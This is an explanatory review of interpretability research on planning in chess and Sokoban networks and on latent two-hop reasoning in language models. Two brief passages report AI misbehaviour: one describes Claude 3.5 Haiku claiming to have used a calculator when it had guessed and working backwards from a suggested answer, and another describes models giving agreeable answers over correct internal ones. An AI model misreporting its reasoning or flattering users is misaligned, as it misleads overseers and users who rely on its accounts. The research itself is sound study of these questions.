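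The importance of the fifth move depended heavily on this pattern. Patching its target square had a strong effect in the set 11223 but hardly any in 11233. For the seventh move, the effect of patching was small, and a probe did only slightly better than on an untrained network. Seven moves therefore seem close to Leela's limit. Probes could also decode the opponent's future moves, although patching the squares of those moves had little effect.

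Head 12 in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move in some puzzles. It responded most when a move and the reply landed on the same square and the player's next move went elsewhere, whether this happened at the start of the line or two moves later. We wouldn't expect a rule for one particular combination to work at different depths, so this is some evidence for a general mechanism. But a few sets of puzzles didn't fit, and the head mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in other lines. Leela seems to have components that are general in some respects and specialised in others.

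To study branching lines, Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and was confident about how each line would continue. Only about 600 of four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the target square of either line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely. Cruz concludes that Leela considers several lines of play.

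The result suggests that Leela represents future moves in both lines, but doesn't establish that it compares them. Move probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering the logit of B's first move raises the probability of A's. If both moves start at 50% and patching lowers only B's logit by 1, A's probability rises to 73%. Two separate pattern detectors, one for each line, would produce the same effect. In these puzzles, head 12 in layer 12 also seemed to handle the two lines independently. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

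### Planning in Sokoban

Researchers have found more detailed evidence of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network in these studies applies three convolutional layers three times before each action and keeps a memory between actions. It learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game.

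Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Together, these readings trace routes across the board. They became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting, as one would expect if the network uses the extra time to improve a plan.

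Bush and colleagues then made the network carry out a different plan, which Jenner's team had not managed with Leela. They built levels with a short and a long route. They then added the probes' directions to the activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. When they edited the third layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of one set of levels and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6% of another. With random directions of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. They had to keep marking the short route as unused at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that a single edit creates a lasting plan.

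In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They define search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network compares plans by their value, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search in this sense. As with Leela, the evidence that the network represents future moves is stronger than the evidence that it compares alternatives.

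A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), goes further than any of the work on Leela by tracing how the network builds its plan. It found that many of the network's channels, which hold one number for each square, directly represent future movement in a particular direction. A high value in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move right. The weights between these channels extend routes square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Where a route meets an obstacle, the network produces negative values, which the same weights carry back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that another route can develop.

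To test whether the network relies on these channels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to 37 of the 59 channels that represent routes lowered the share of solved levels by 41.3%, while doing it to the 37 channels that don't represent routes lowered it by 10.5%. Using their account of the mechanism, the researchers also multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the network then solved a 40×40 level even though it had trained only on 10×10 boards. Patterns learned for particular small boards would be unlikely to carry over to a larger one.

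Leela's design makes a mechanism like this harder to learn. The Sokoban network applies the same weights at every square and repeats its layers, so it can use one routine to extend a route repeatedly. Leela's 15 layers each have their own weights and run only once, so Leela would have to learn the routine separately in each layer that uses it.

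## Chained facts in language models

Leela has to represent a future move and use it within a single pass through its layers. Language models face a similar task when a question combines two facts that they learned separately. An example is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The model has to find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. If it must answer immediately, it can't write the year down first, so it has to retrieve both facts in a single pass.

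Researchers call this **latent two-hop reasoning**. The answer is g(f(x)), where x is the person, f gives the birth year and g gives the host of that year's Games. A model that computes the relation finds f(x) and uses it to look up the host.

### Right answers without the year

A model can also get this question right without using the year. Johansson is American, so her name often appears near "United States" in training text. The United States has also hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so it is a good guess whoever the question is about. Both cues fail for Rihanna, a singer from Barbados born in 1988, when South Korea hosted.

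In 2024, researchers built a test without such shortcuts. They removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text, and questions that a model could guess from part of the wording. They then measured **latent composability**:

latent composability = questions with both facts and the combination right / questions with both facts right

Questions don't count if the model lacks one of the facts, because failing them wouldn't show difficulty in combining facts. The best models of the time scored about 80% when the intermediate fact was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year, as in the Olympics question.

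Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, report the **compositionality gap**, which is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it gets each step right separately. On four tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion weights, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. Most of that improvement came at smaller sizes, and there was none between the 70-billion model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion model. Their tasks include naming the capital of the country where a landmark stands. Landmarks and capitals often occur together in text, so some successes may come from shortcuts.

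Invented facts remove this doubt. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and asked questions that required combining them. For example, a model might learn which programming language a fictional person likes, then have to name the language's creator, without ever having seen the person and the creator together. The models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, but they failed when both were invented. The successes are strong evidence that the models can chain facts without writing out the intermediate steps.

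One possible explanation is where the model stores each fact. If it retrieves the intermediate fact in layer 20 but stores the second fact in layer 10, it has the intermediate fact too late to look up the second. A widely known fact may be available in many layers, while a fact learned in brief extra training may be available in only a few.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models do much better. A set of questions from around the start of 2026 asks, for instance, for the element whose atomic number equals the age at which someone died. Always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. These are some of the scores without written reasoning:

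| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Users can't switch off that model's reasoning, so the test counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, though there is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected. Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions.

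Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on these questions, although it got 99.7% of the single steps right. If chaining were no harder than retrieving each fact separately, it should have answered about 99% of the two-step questions. It did far better when the prompt contained tables of the facts it needed. With the tables and the question repeated, it answered every two-step and three-step question and over 75% of the four-step ones. Its main difficulty therefore seems to be using one fact to retrieve another from memory, rather than following a chain as such.

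Smaller models can fail to follow a chain even when all its facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models the birth years of three people, stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and then asked for the birth year of one of the others. Guessing would score 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

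In September 2026, Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 newly written prompts. OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. One family of questions starts from a city and asks for the inventor after whom its airport is named, then for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Subramani made the question longer by describing the city indirectly:

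| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

All four questions end the same way and have the same answer, so a cue in the shared wording would work equally well for each. Astra's falling accuracy suggests that it has to work through the added steps, though longer questions may also be harder for other reasons. Each row is a single question asked 20 or 50 times, so the percentages measure how reliably a model answers that question, not how often it can answer questions of that length.

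Subramani suspects that Astra's design helps. In a looped transformer, activations pass through the same layers more than once, so a fact stored in an early layer would be available again even if the model found the previous fact in a later layer. Nobody has tested this explanation on Astra's internals, and Raschka, also in September 2026, still described accounts of its architecture as rumours.

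The trend extends beyond chained facts. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about three minutes. The task length at which frontier models reach that success rate had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

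### Looking for the intermediate fact

If a model first finds the birth year and then uses it to find the host country, the year should appear somewhere in its activations. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for such intermediate results with the **logit lens**. This method takes the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for each word, and applies it to an earlier layer. They gave each intermediate result a score of 1/r, where r is its rank among all the words.

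Llama 3 (3B) showed two patterns. When the task was to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, such as "auténtico" for "bogus", the English opposite, "authentic", typically reached a high rank before the Spanish word did. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director left no detectable trace, even when the model answered correctly. Across all tasks, 82% of examples had either a very weak trace of the intermediate answer (a score below 0.1) or a clear one (at least 0.5).

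Khandelwal and Pavlick call the second pattern direct processing. It was most common in tasks where a simple map, fitted to 100 examples, could approximate the model's output vector for the answer from its input vector for the subject. The fit of this map accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks in the strength of the trace. Accuracy was much less closely related to the trace's strength, so direct processing can work well.

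A direct route can still be a shortcut, because it would fail if the facts changed. Suppose researchers teach a model that Iraq has moved its capital from Baghdad to Basra. If the model identifies a landmark's country and then looks up that country's capital, it should answer "Basra" for landmarks in Iraq. A model that links each landmark directly to Baghdad would still answer "Baghdad".

The logit lens can miss an intermediate result that the model stores in another form. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second decoding method and with interventions, so it's less likely that the lens missed one in their study. But finding an intermediate result doesn't prove that the model uses it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work in which models retrieved the intermediate fact correctly but their later layers often didn't use it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions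 the common assumption that the steps of a chain follow the order of the layers.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found both routes in a single answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million more interpretable features and drew an **attribution graph**, a diagram of which features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

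The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", California's capital.

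Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs real two-step reasoning, but that this "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning. A shortcut would link Dallas directly to Austin without using Texas, and the two city names often occur together in text. The swap shows that the route through the state can determine the answer, but not how much each route normally contributes. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their usual values, and chose how strongly to activate the replacements. A large enough change could override a direct route that normally contributes a good deal.

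"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" presents examples selected because its method could explain them. It reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, so the Dallas result shows that such a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

### A swap with three possible answers

The swap from Texas to California has another weakness. The California features were copied from the Oakland prompt, whose answer is also "Sacramento". If those features carried the answer itself, the model could output "Sacramento" without looking up California's capital. The researchers copied only features they had labelled as representing the state, which makes this less likely, but they describe such labels as rough.

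Taking the California features from a different prompt would distinguish these possibilities. Suppose they came from a question about the largest city in the state containing Oakland, whose answer is Los Angeles. An output of "Austin" would then mean that the swap had no effect. "Los Angeles" would mean that the features carried a finished answer, and "Sacramento" would mean that the model had combined the new state with the original question.

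In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) used a similar design for questions about a text in the prompt. They copied middle-layer activations from a run with one story and question into a run with another. The models then answered the first question using the second story. For example, if the first question asked for the city and the second story was about Bob in Paris, the output was "Paris". This shows that the copied activations carried the question rather than its answer. However, each question needed only one lookup.

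#### Four tests in order

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, November 2026) developed this idea into a protocol for two-step questions. The motivation was a theory of consciousness in which specialised processes share information through a common workspace, but the tests apply to any network whose parts exchange information.

One language model with 6.9 million weights has separate modules that can communicate only through the workspace. The source module can read who holds each object, and the receiver module can read where each person is. Answering "Where is the football?" requires both facts.

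| Test | Intervention | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Set all messages to zero | The modules ignore the messages |
| Content | Replace the source's message with one from another input | The receiver only passes on a finished answer |
| Mechanism | Change only what the receiver looks up in its memory | The message affects the answer without changing the lookup |
| Breadth | Send one message to three receivers | Only one receiver can use the message |

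The most important test is the content test, in which He and Wu copy the source's message from a second input into the run on the original input. In the original input, Jeff is in the room with the football, and Bill is at the hospital. In the second, Bill is in the kitchen with the football. If the receiver doesn't use the message, the answer remains "room". If the message contains a finished answer, the output is "kitchen". If the message identifies Bill and the receiver looks up his location in its own memory, the output is "hospital".

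The researchers test the mechanism in two ways. First, they keep the new message but restore the receiver's original memory queries. If "room" returns, the message must act by changing what the receiver looks up. Then they keep the original message but insert the changed queries. If this produces "hospital", the changed lookup is enough by itself.

#### Calibration and results

He and Wu first checked the content test on four small networks that they had designed to use a known method. In two, the source had to compute the answer and the receiver could only pass it on. In the other two, the receiver had to look up the location. The test identified the method correctly in all 4,096 cases.

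Four copies of the main model answered 98% of new two-step questions correctly. Setting the messages to zero lowered this accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on one-step questions by at most 2.3 points. When a message was swapped for one from another input, the models gave the combined answer, like "hospital" in the example, in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the swap. Restoring the original queries brought back the original output in all but one case, and inserting only the changed queries reproduced the effect of the swap in all but one. In a version with three receivers, a single message made all three give the correct combined answer 84% of the time.

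In these models, therefore, the receiver does combine the message with its own knowledge. Two other networks, with the same design but different training data, differed from each other. Both answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, and both failed without the workspace. An ordinary swap, in which the finished answer and the combined answer are the same, also gave identical results for both. The content test showed that one passed on a finished answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other combined the facts in all 512.

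Passing on a finished answer isn't necessarily a shortcut, because the source may have computed both steps. In another network, one module had access to all the facts and did the whole computation, so replacing the messages never changed an output. The protocol identifies where the network combines the steps, and a network can compute the relation in any of these places.

Swapping can also detect an active route that the model could do without. He and Wu trained two models with a second connection between the modules. Swapping a message changed 76 and 134 answers to the combined one, compared with 3 and 2 for random changes of similar size, even though setting the workspace to zero lost only 22 and 6 of 512 correct answers. The same approach could show whether Claude's route through Texas is active even when a direct route would be enough.

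The evidence from ordinary language models is still limited. He and Wu applied the content and mechanism tests to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which wrote a name and later looked it up in a table of codes. Swapping the name's representation raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. Because the name was already in the text, the experiment didn't test silent two-step reasoning. To apply the protocol to the Olympics question, researchers would first have to find the activations that carry the year. A large model has no built-in boundary between the part that finds the year and the part that finds the host.

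### Why written steps don't settle it

Suppose a model writes that Johansson was born in 1984, that Los Angeles hosted the 1984 Games, and that the answer is therefore the United States. The model produces each word in a separate pass, so once "1984" is in the text, later passes can read it and only have to find the host. This works even if the model can't combine the facts within one pass. The models trained on invented facts answered well when they wrote out the steps but failed to combine two invented facts in a single pass.

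Written steps can also differ from the computation behind the answer. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news report on Anthropic's 2025 research, describes a problem for which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator. The attribution graph showed that it had guessed, and its answer was wrong. When the prompt suggested a solution, the model worked backwards from it instead of solving the problem. Similarly, a model could link Johansson directly to the United States and then write a birth year that fits.

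To test whether the model uses the year it wrote, researchers can change that year to 1988 before the model continues. If the answer becomes South Korea, the model is using the written year. If the answer remains the United States, it probably doesn't depend on the written year. Neither result shows what the model would do if it had to answer without writing the year first.

A written chain may also leave out steps that the model does perform. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model able to take two steps in each pass could reason twice as deeply with a chain of the same length. If a model's written reasoning goes straight from Johansson to "Los Angeles", the model may have found 1984 without writing it down, or it may have used a direct association. The text is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an intervention on the activations in that pass.

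## When a network computes the right answer and does not give it

A network can work out a relation correctly and still give the answer that a cue suggests. To describe such cases, we need to separate three claims about an internal result, such as "this sacrifice leads to mate":

- **Presence** means that the network computes the result.
- **Use** means that the result affects the output, for instance by raising the logit of the winning move.
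- **Control** means that the result decides the output, so the answer follows it even when other influences favour a different answer.

A probe with good controls can support the claim that a result is present in the network, and patching that lowers the log odds of the right answer can support the claim that the network uses the result. To establish that the result controls the answer, researchers have to show that changing the result changes the answer itself, including on inputs where a cue favors a different answer. A result may control the answer on only some kinds of input.

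### A correct signal and a stronger cue

Suppose a chess network chooses between a sacrifice and a quiet move, and only two things affect the choice. Look-ahead adds 2 to the logit of whichever move wins, and a preference for safe play adds 2.5 to the logit of the quiet move. The winning move's lead over the other move is then:

| Winning move | Lead from look-ahead | Lead from safe play | Total lead | Probability of winning move | Probability without look-ahead |
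|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 98.9% | 92.4% |
| Sacrifice | 2 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 37.8% | 7.6% |

If the network always plays the more probable move, it misses every winning sacrifice, just as a network without look-ahead would. Look-ahead still affects the output, because removing it would cut the sacrifice's probability from 38% to 8%, but it never determines which move the network plays. If sacrifices win in only one position in a hundred, the network still scores 99%.

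### Chess puzzles that Leela solves midway

Sandmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in Leela. They read a move from every layer with a version of the logit lens, setting the outputs of all later attention and MLP steps to zero and passing the result to the network's usual last step. This method has no trained parts, so unlike a probe it can't learn the answer itself. In matches between these shortened networks, the Elo rating rose from 609 after layer 0 to 1,117 after layer 11, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network.

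They then collected 8,648 hard puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. They kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it could play the rest of the solution. Similar filters produced 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves, so these "forgotten" puzzles are not rare.

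In one of them, Black can sacrifice the queen with check on b1 and then mate with a rook. After layer 13, the second-to-last, the queen move has a probability of 57% and a pawn advance 9%. In the final output, the probabilities are 36.0% and 36.1%, so Leela advances the pawn and is left with a lost position. The last layer shifts the difference between the two logits by about 1.9 toward the pawn move. Yet Leela estimates its winning chances at 99.3% after the queen move and 0.2% after the pawn move.

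The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68%. The four other Leela networks the researchers examined also lost solutions this way.

Some of the midway solutions must be luck. Reading a move from so many layers gives each puzzle many chances to count as solved, and early layers favour captures and checks, and most winning moves are one or the other. The last layer provides better evidence. In the forgotten puzzles, the winning move ranks first in 43.7% of cases just before this layer and in 63.4% after its attention step, but the final MLP then lowers its rank. The last layer still helps overall. Across the forgotten and solved puzzles, Leela finds 73% of the winning first moves with it and would find about 68% without it.

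#### Did look-ahead find the moves?

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the original look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles that suited the test, patching the third move's target square lowered the winning move's log odds further than 95% of patches to random squares did. A probe for the third move was 79% accurate, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

Look-ahead is therefore still active in most of these puzzles, but it may not have produced the midway solutions. To test whether it did, the researchers cut the attention link that carries information from the third move's target square to the first's, then read Leela's preferred move just before the last layer. They did this in 2,068 puzzles where they had detected look-ahead and the winning move ranked first at that point. Cutting the link displaced the winning move in 29.9% of them, while cutting all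 the head's other links displaced it in 9.8%. Cutting the same link in a second head as well raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. Both of these figures are lower bounds on how often the winning move depended on look-ahead, because the information can take other routes. In the remaining puzzles, Leela may have found the move by recognising a pattern.

Leela's estimate of its winning chances is another reason for caution. Before the first move, it averages 21.6% in forgotten puzzles and 63.0% in solved ones, although a network that had established a forced win should give an estimate near 100%. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the estimate reflects all the moves Leela might play, including the wrong ones. If we average its estimates after each possible move, weighted by the move's probability, we get 23.0%, close to the original 21.6%. But we would expect the same agreement if Leela had rated the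 winning move as promising without computing that it wins.

Leela's training objective doesn't explain the errors. The network learns to imitate a search program, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. These positions probably never occurred in training, so training didn't correct behavior that works in ordinary games. In normal use, Leela's own search corrects most of the errors, finding the winning move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when limited to 8 positions and in 97.8% when limited to 800.

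### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the errors to a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used an old version of Stockfish that scores features such as threats and king safety separately. If c is one of these scores and π(m) is the probability a layer gives to move m, the layer's preference for c is the average change in c that its moves would produce:

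preference = Σ<sub>m</sub> π(m) [c(after m) − c(before m)]

In 10,000 ordinary positions, early and middle layers favoured making threats and exposing the opponent's king. Late layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the errors, the researchers found the direction v that increases a given preference fastest, and pushed the activations on every square along it:

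h′ = h + αnv

Here h is a square's activations, n is their average length at that layer, v has length 1, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, with α = −0.5. The researchers chose it using a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. The same setting then recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that were also in the general set.

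This effect is large, but it doesn't prove that a preference for safety had been blocking the solutions. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a push towards such moves would find many solutions even if no such preference had been blocking them. In the general set, the same push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to recover.

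The researchers tested this objection by measuring how well each Stockfish score separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the alternatives. Scores that separated them better also tended to recover more forgotten puzzles (correlation 0.45). But three of the four safety-related scores worked clearly better for steering than this relationship predicts, and the fourth only slightly better. The type of move therefore probably explains only part of the effect.

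Successful steering also does not show which part of a network causes a behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a case in which edits to one part of a model gave seemingly very strong but misleading evidence that this part was responsible for a behaviour. In Leela, steering at layer 2 solved 92.1% of the general set, almost as much as steering at layer 13.

The push at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In these, the winning move's probability changed little in the middle layers, and about three quarters of its gain in log odds arose in the last layer. This suggests that the push weakened something the last layer does, which supports Sandmann and colleagues' account better than the recovery rate alone does.

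There is good evidence that the last layer often suppresses a winning move and that steering counteracts this. The evidence that a preference for safety causes the suppression is weaker, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't say precisely how the network implements such a preference. A more direct test would be to find the neurons in the final MLP that lower a winning sacrifice's logit and check whether they also lower the logits of risky moves in ordinary positions.

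Sandmann and colleagues cite similar findings in language models. In those studies, researchers could read the correct answer from the middle layers, but false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user changed the final answer.

### Birds on the wrong background

Image classifiers that rely on a background can also contain the information they need to ignore it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird more or less often. They then tested the networks on full images and on birds against plain grey. The figures are for the worst group, meaning the combination of bird and background (or just the kind of bird, on grey) with the lowest accuracy:

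| Background matches bird in training | Full images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last network did worse than guessing on one kind of conflict image, but recognised the birds well when the background was removed. The bird therefore affected the output without any retraining, but often did not determine it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits for a full image are roughly the sum of the logits for the bird and the background alone, much like the two leads in the chess example.

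To change the balance, they kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small dataset in which every combination of class and cue was equally common. For Waterbirds, about 500 images were enough. The new layer is in effect a linear probe trained on data where the cue doesn't predict the answer.

| Task | Cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
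|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data. They fall because the cue usually gives the right answer there.

#### Where the useful features come from

A network that does well after its last layer is retrained may have learned the useful features before it was trained on the task. A network trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds reached 88.7% accuracy on the worst group with only a new last layer, while one trained on Waterbirds without ImageNet reached 53.9%. On CelebA, training on ImageNet alone gave 73.1%, and training on CelebA alone gave 85.0%. The bird features therefore came largely from ImageNet, while training on CelebA contributed much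 more to the hair features.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Dominoes images to tell a 7 from a 9 in the bottom half, while a 0 or 1 in the top half always matched the answer in training. The network's accuracy on its worst group was 0%, but training a new last layer raised it to 99%. As a control, they trained a new last layer for the same task on a network that had seen only the 0s and 1s. It reached about 92%, so most of the 99% could come from general features of digits. When the bottom half showed clothing instead, the two networks gave similar results after retraining, so the retraining gave no evidence that the first network had learned anything about clothes.

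Retraining the last layer also can't fully repair a network whose earlier layers favour the cue. It raised an ImageNet network's preference for shape over texture from 21.4% to 34.0%, far less than training the whole network on repainted photographs did.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reproduced the gain on Waterbirds and also tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. In their training data, nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin nearby, but none of the malignant ones did. For lesions without a patch, retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant ones from 64.4% to 85.8% but lowered it on benign ones from 94.3% to 77.7%.

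Much of this change may be a general shift towards answering "malignant". Benign lesions made up 88% of the original training data but only half of the data used to train the new layer. The average of the two accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%.

Le and colleagues also used heat maps to examine single neurons. The new layer still relied on some neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can't separate the two signals within such a neuron. The researchers caution that the heat maps may not be accurate. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that shortcut learning is spread across the whole network, and they conclude that repairs aimed at particular layers should depend on the dataset and the network's design.

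### Missing or outweighed?

A network that fails on every conflict input may not compute the relation, or may compute it but give it too little weight. Weakening the cue can help tell these cases apart. In the chess example, if the quiet move's lead from safe play fell from 2.5 to 1.5, the network with look-ahead would start to play winning sacrifices. A network without look-ahead would still choose the quiet move, and would do no better than chance once the preference for safe play was gone.

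Retraining only the last layer could also help to explain BERT's failures on HANS. McCoy and colleagues retrained the whole network, which may have taught it distinctions it hadn't made before. If training a new last layer on balanced examples fixed these failures, the earlier layers must already have contained the necessary information. Doing the same with a BERT that had never trained on MNLI would then show whether that information came from pretraining.

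Claims that an algorithm governs a network's behaviour need a different check. The original look-ahead experiments used only puzzles that Leela solves, so they could show that look-ahead affects its moves but not how often something else determines them. To measure how much look-ahead controls Leela's moves, researchers need to include puzzles that Leela gets wrong and report how often its move follows the result of look-ahead when the two could differ.
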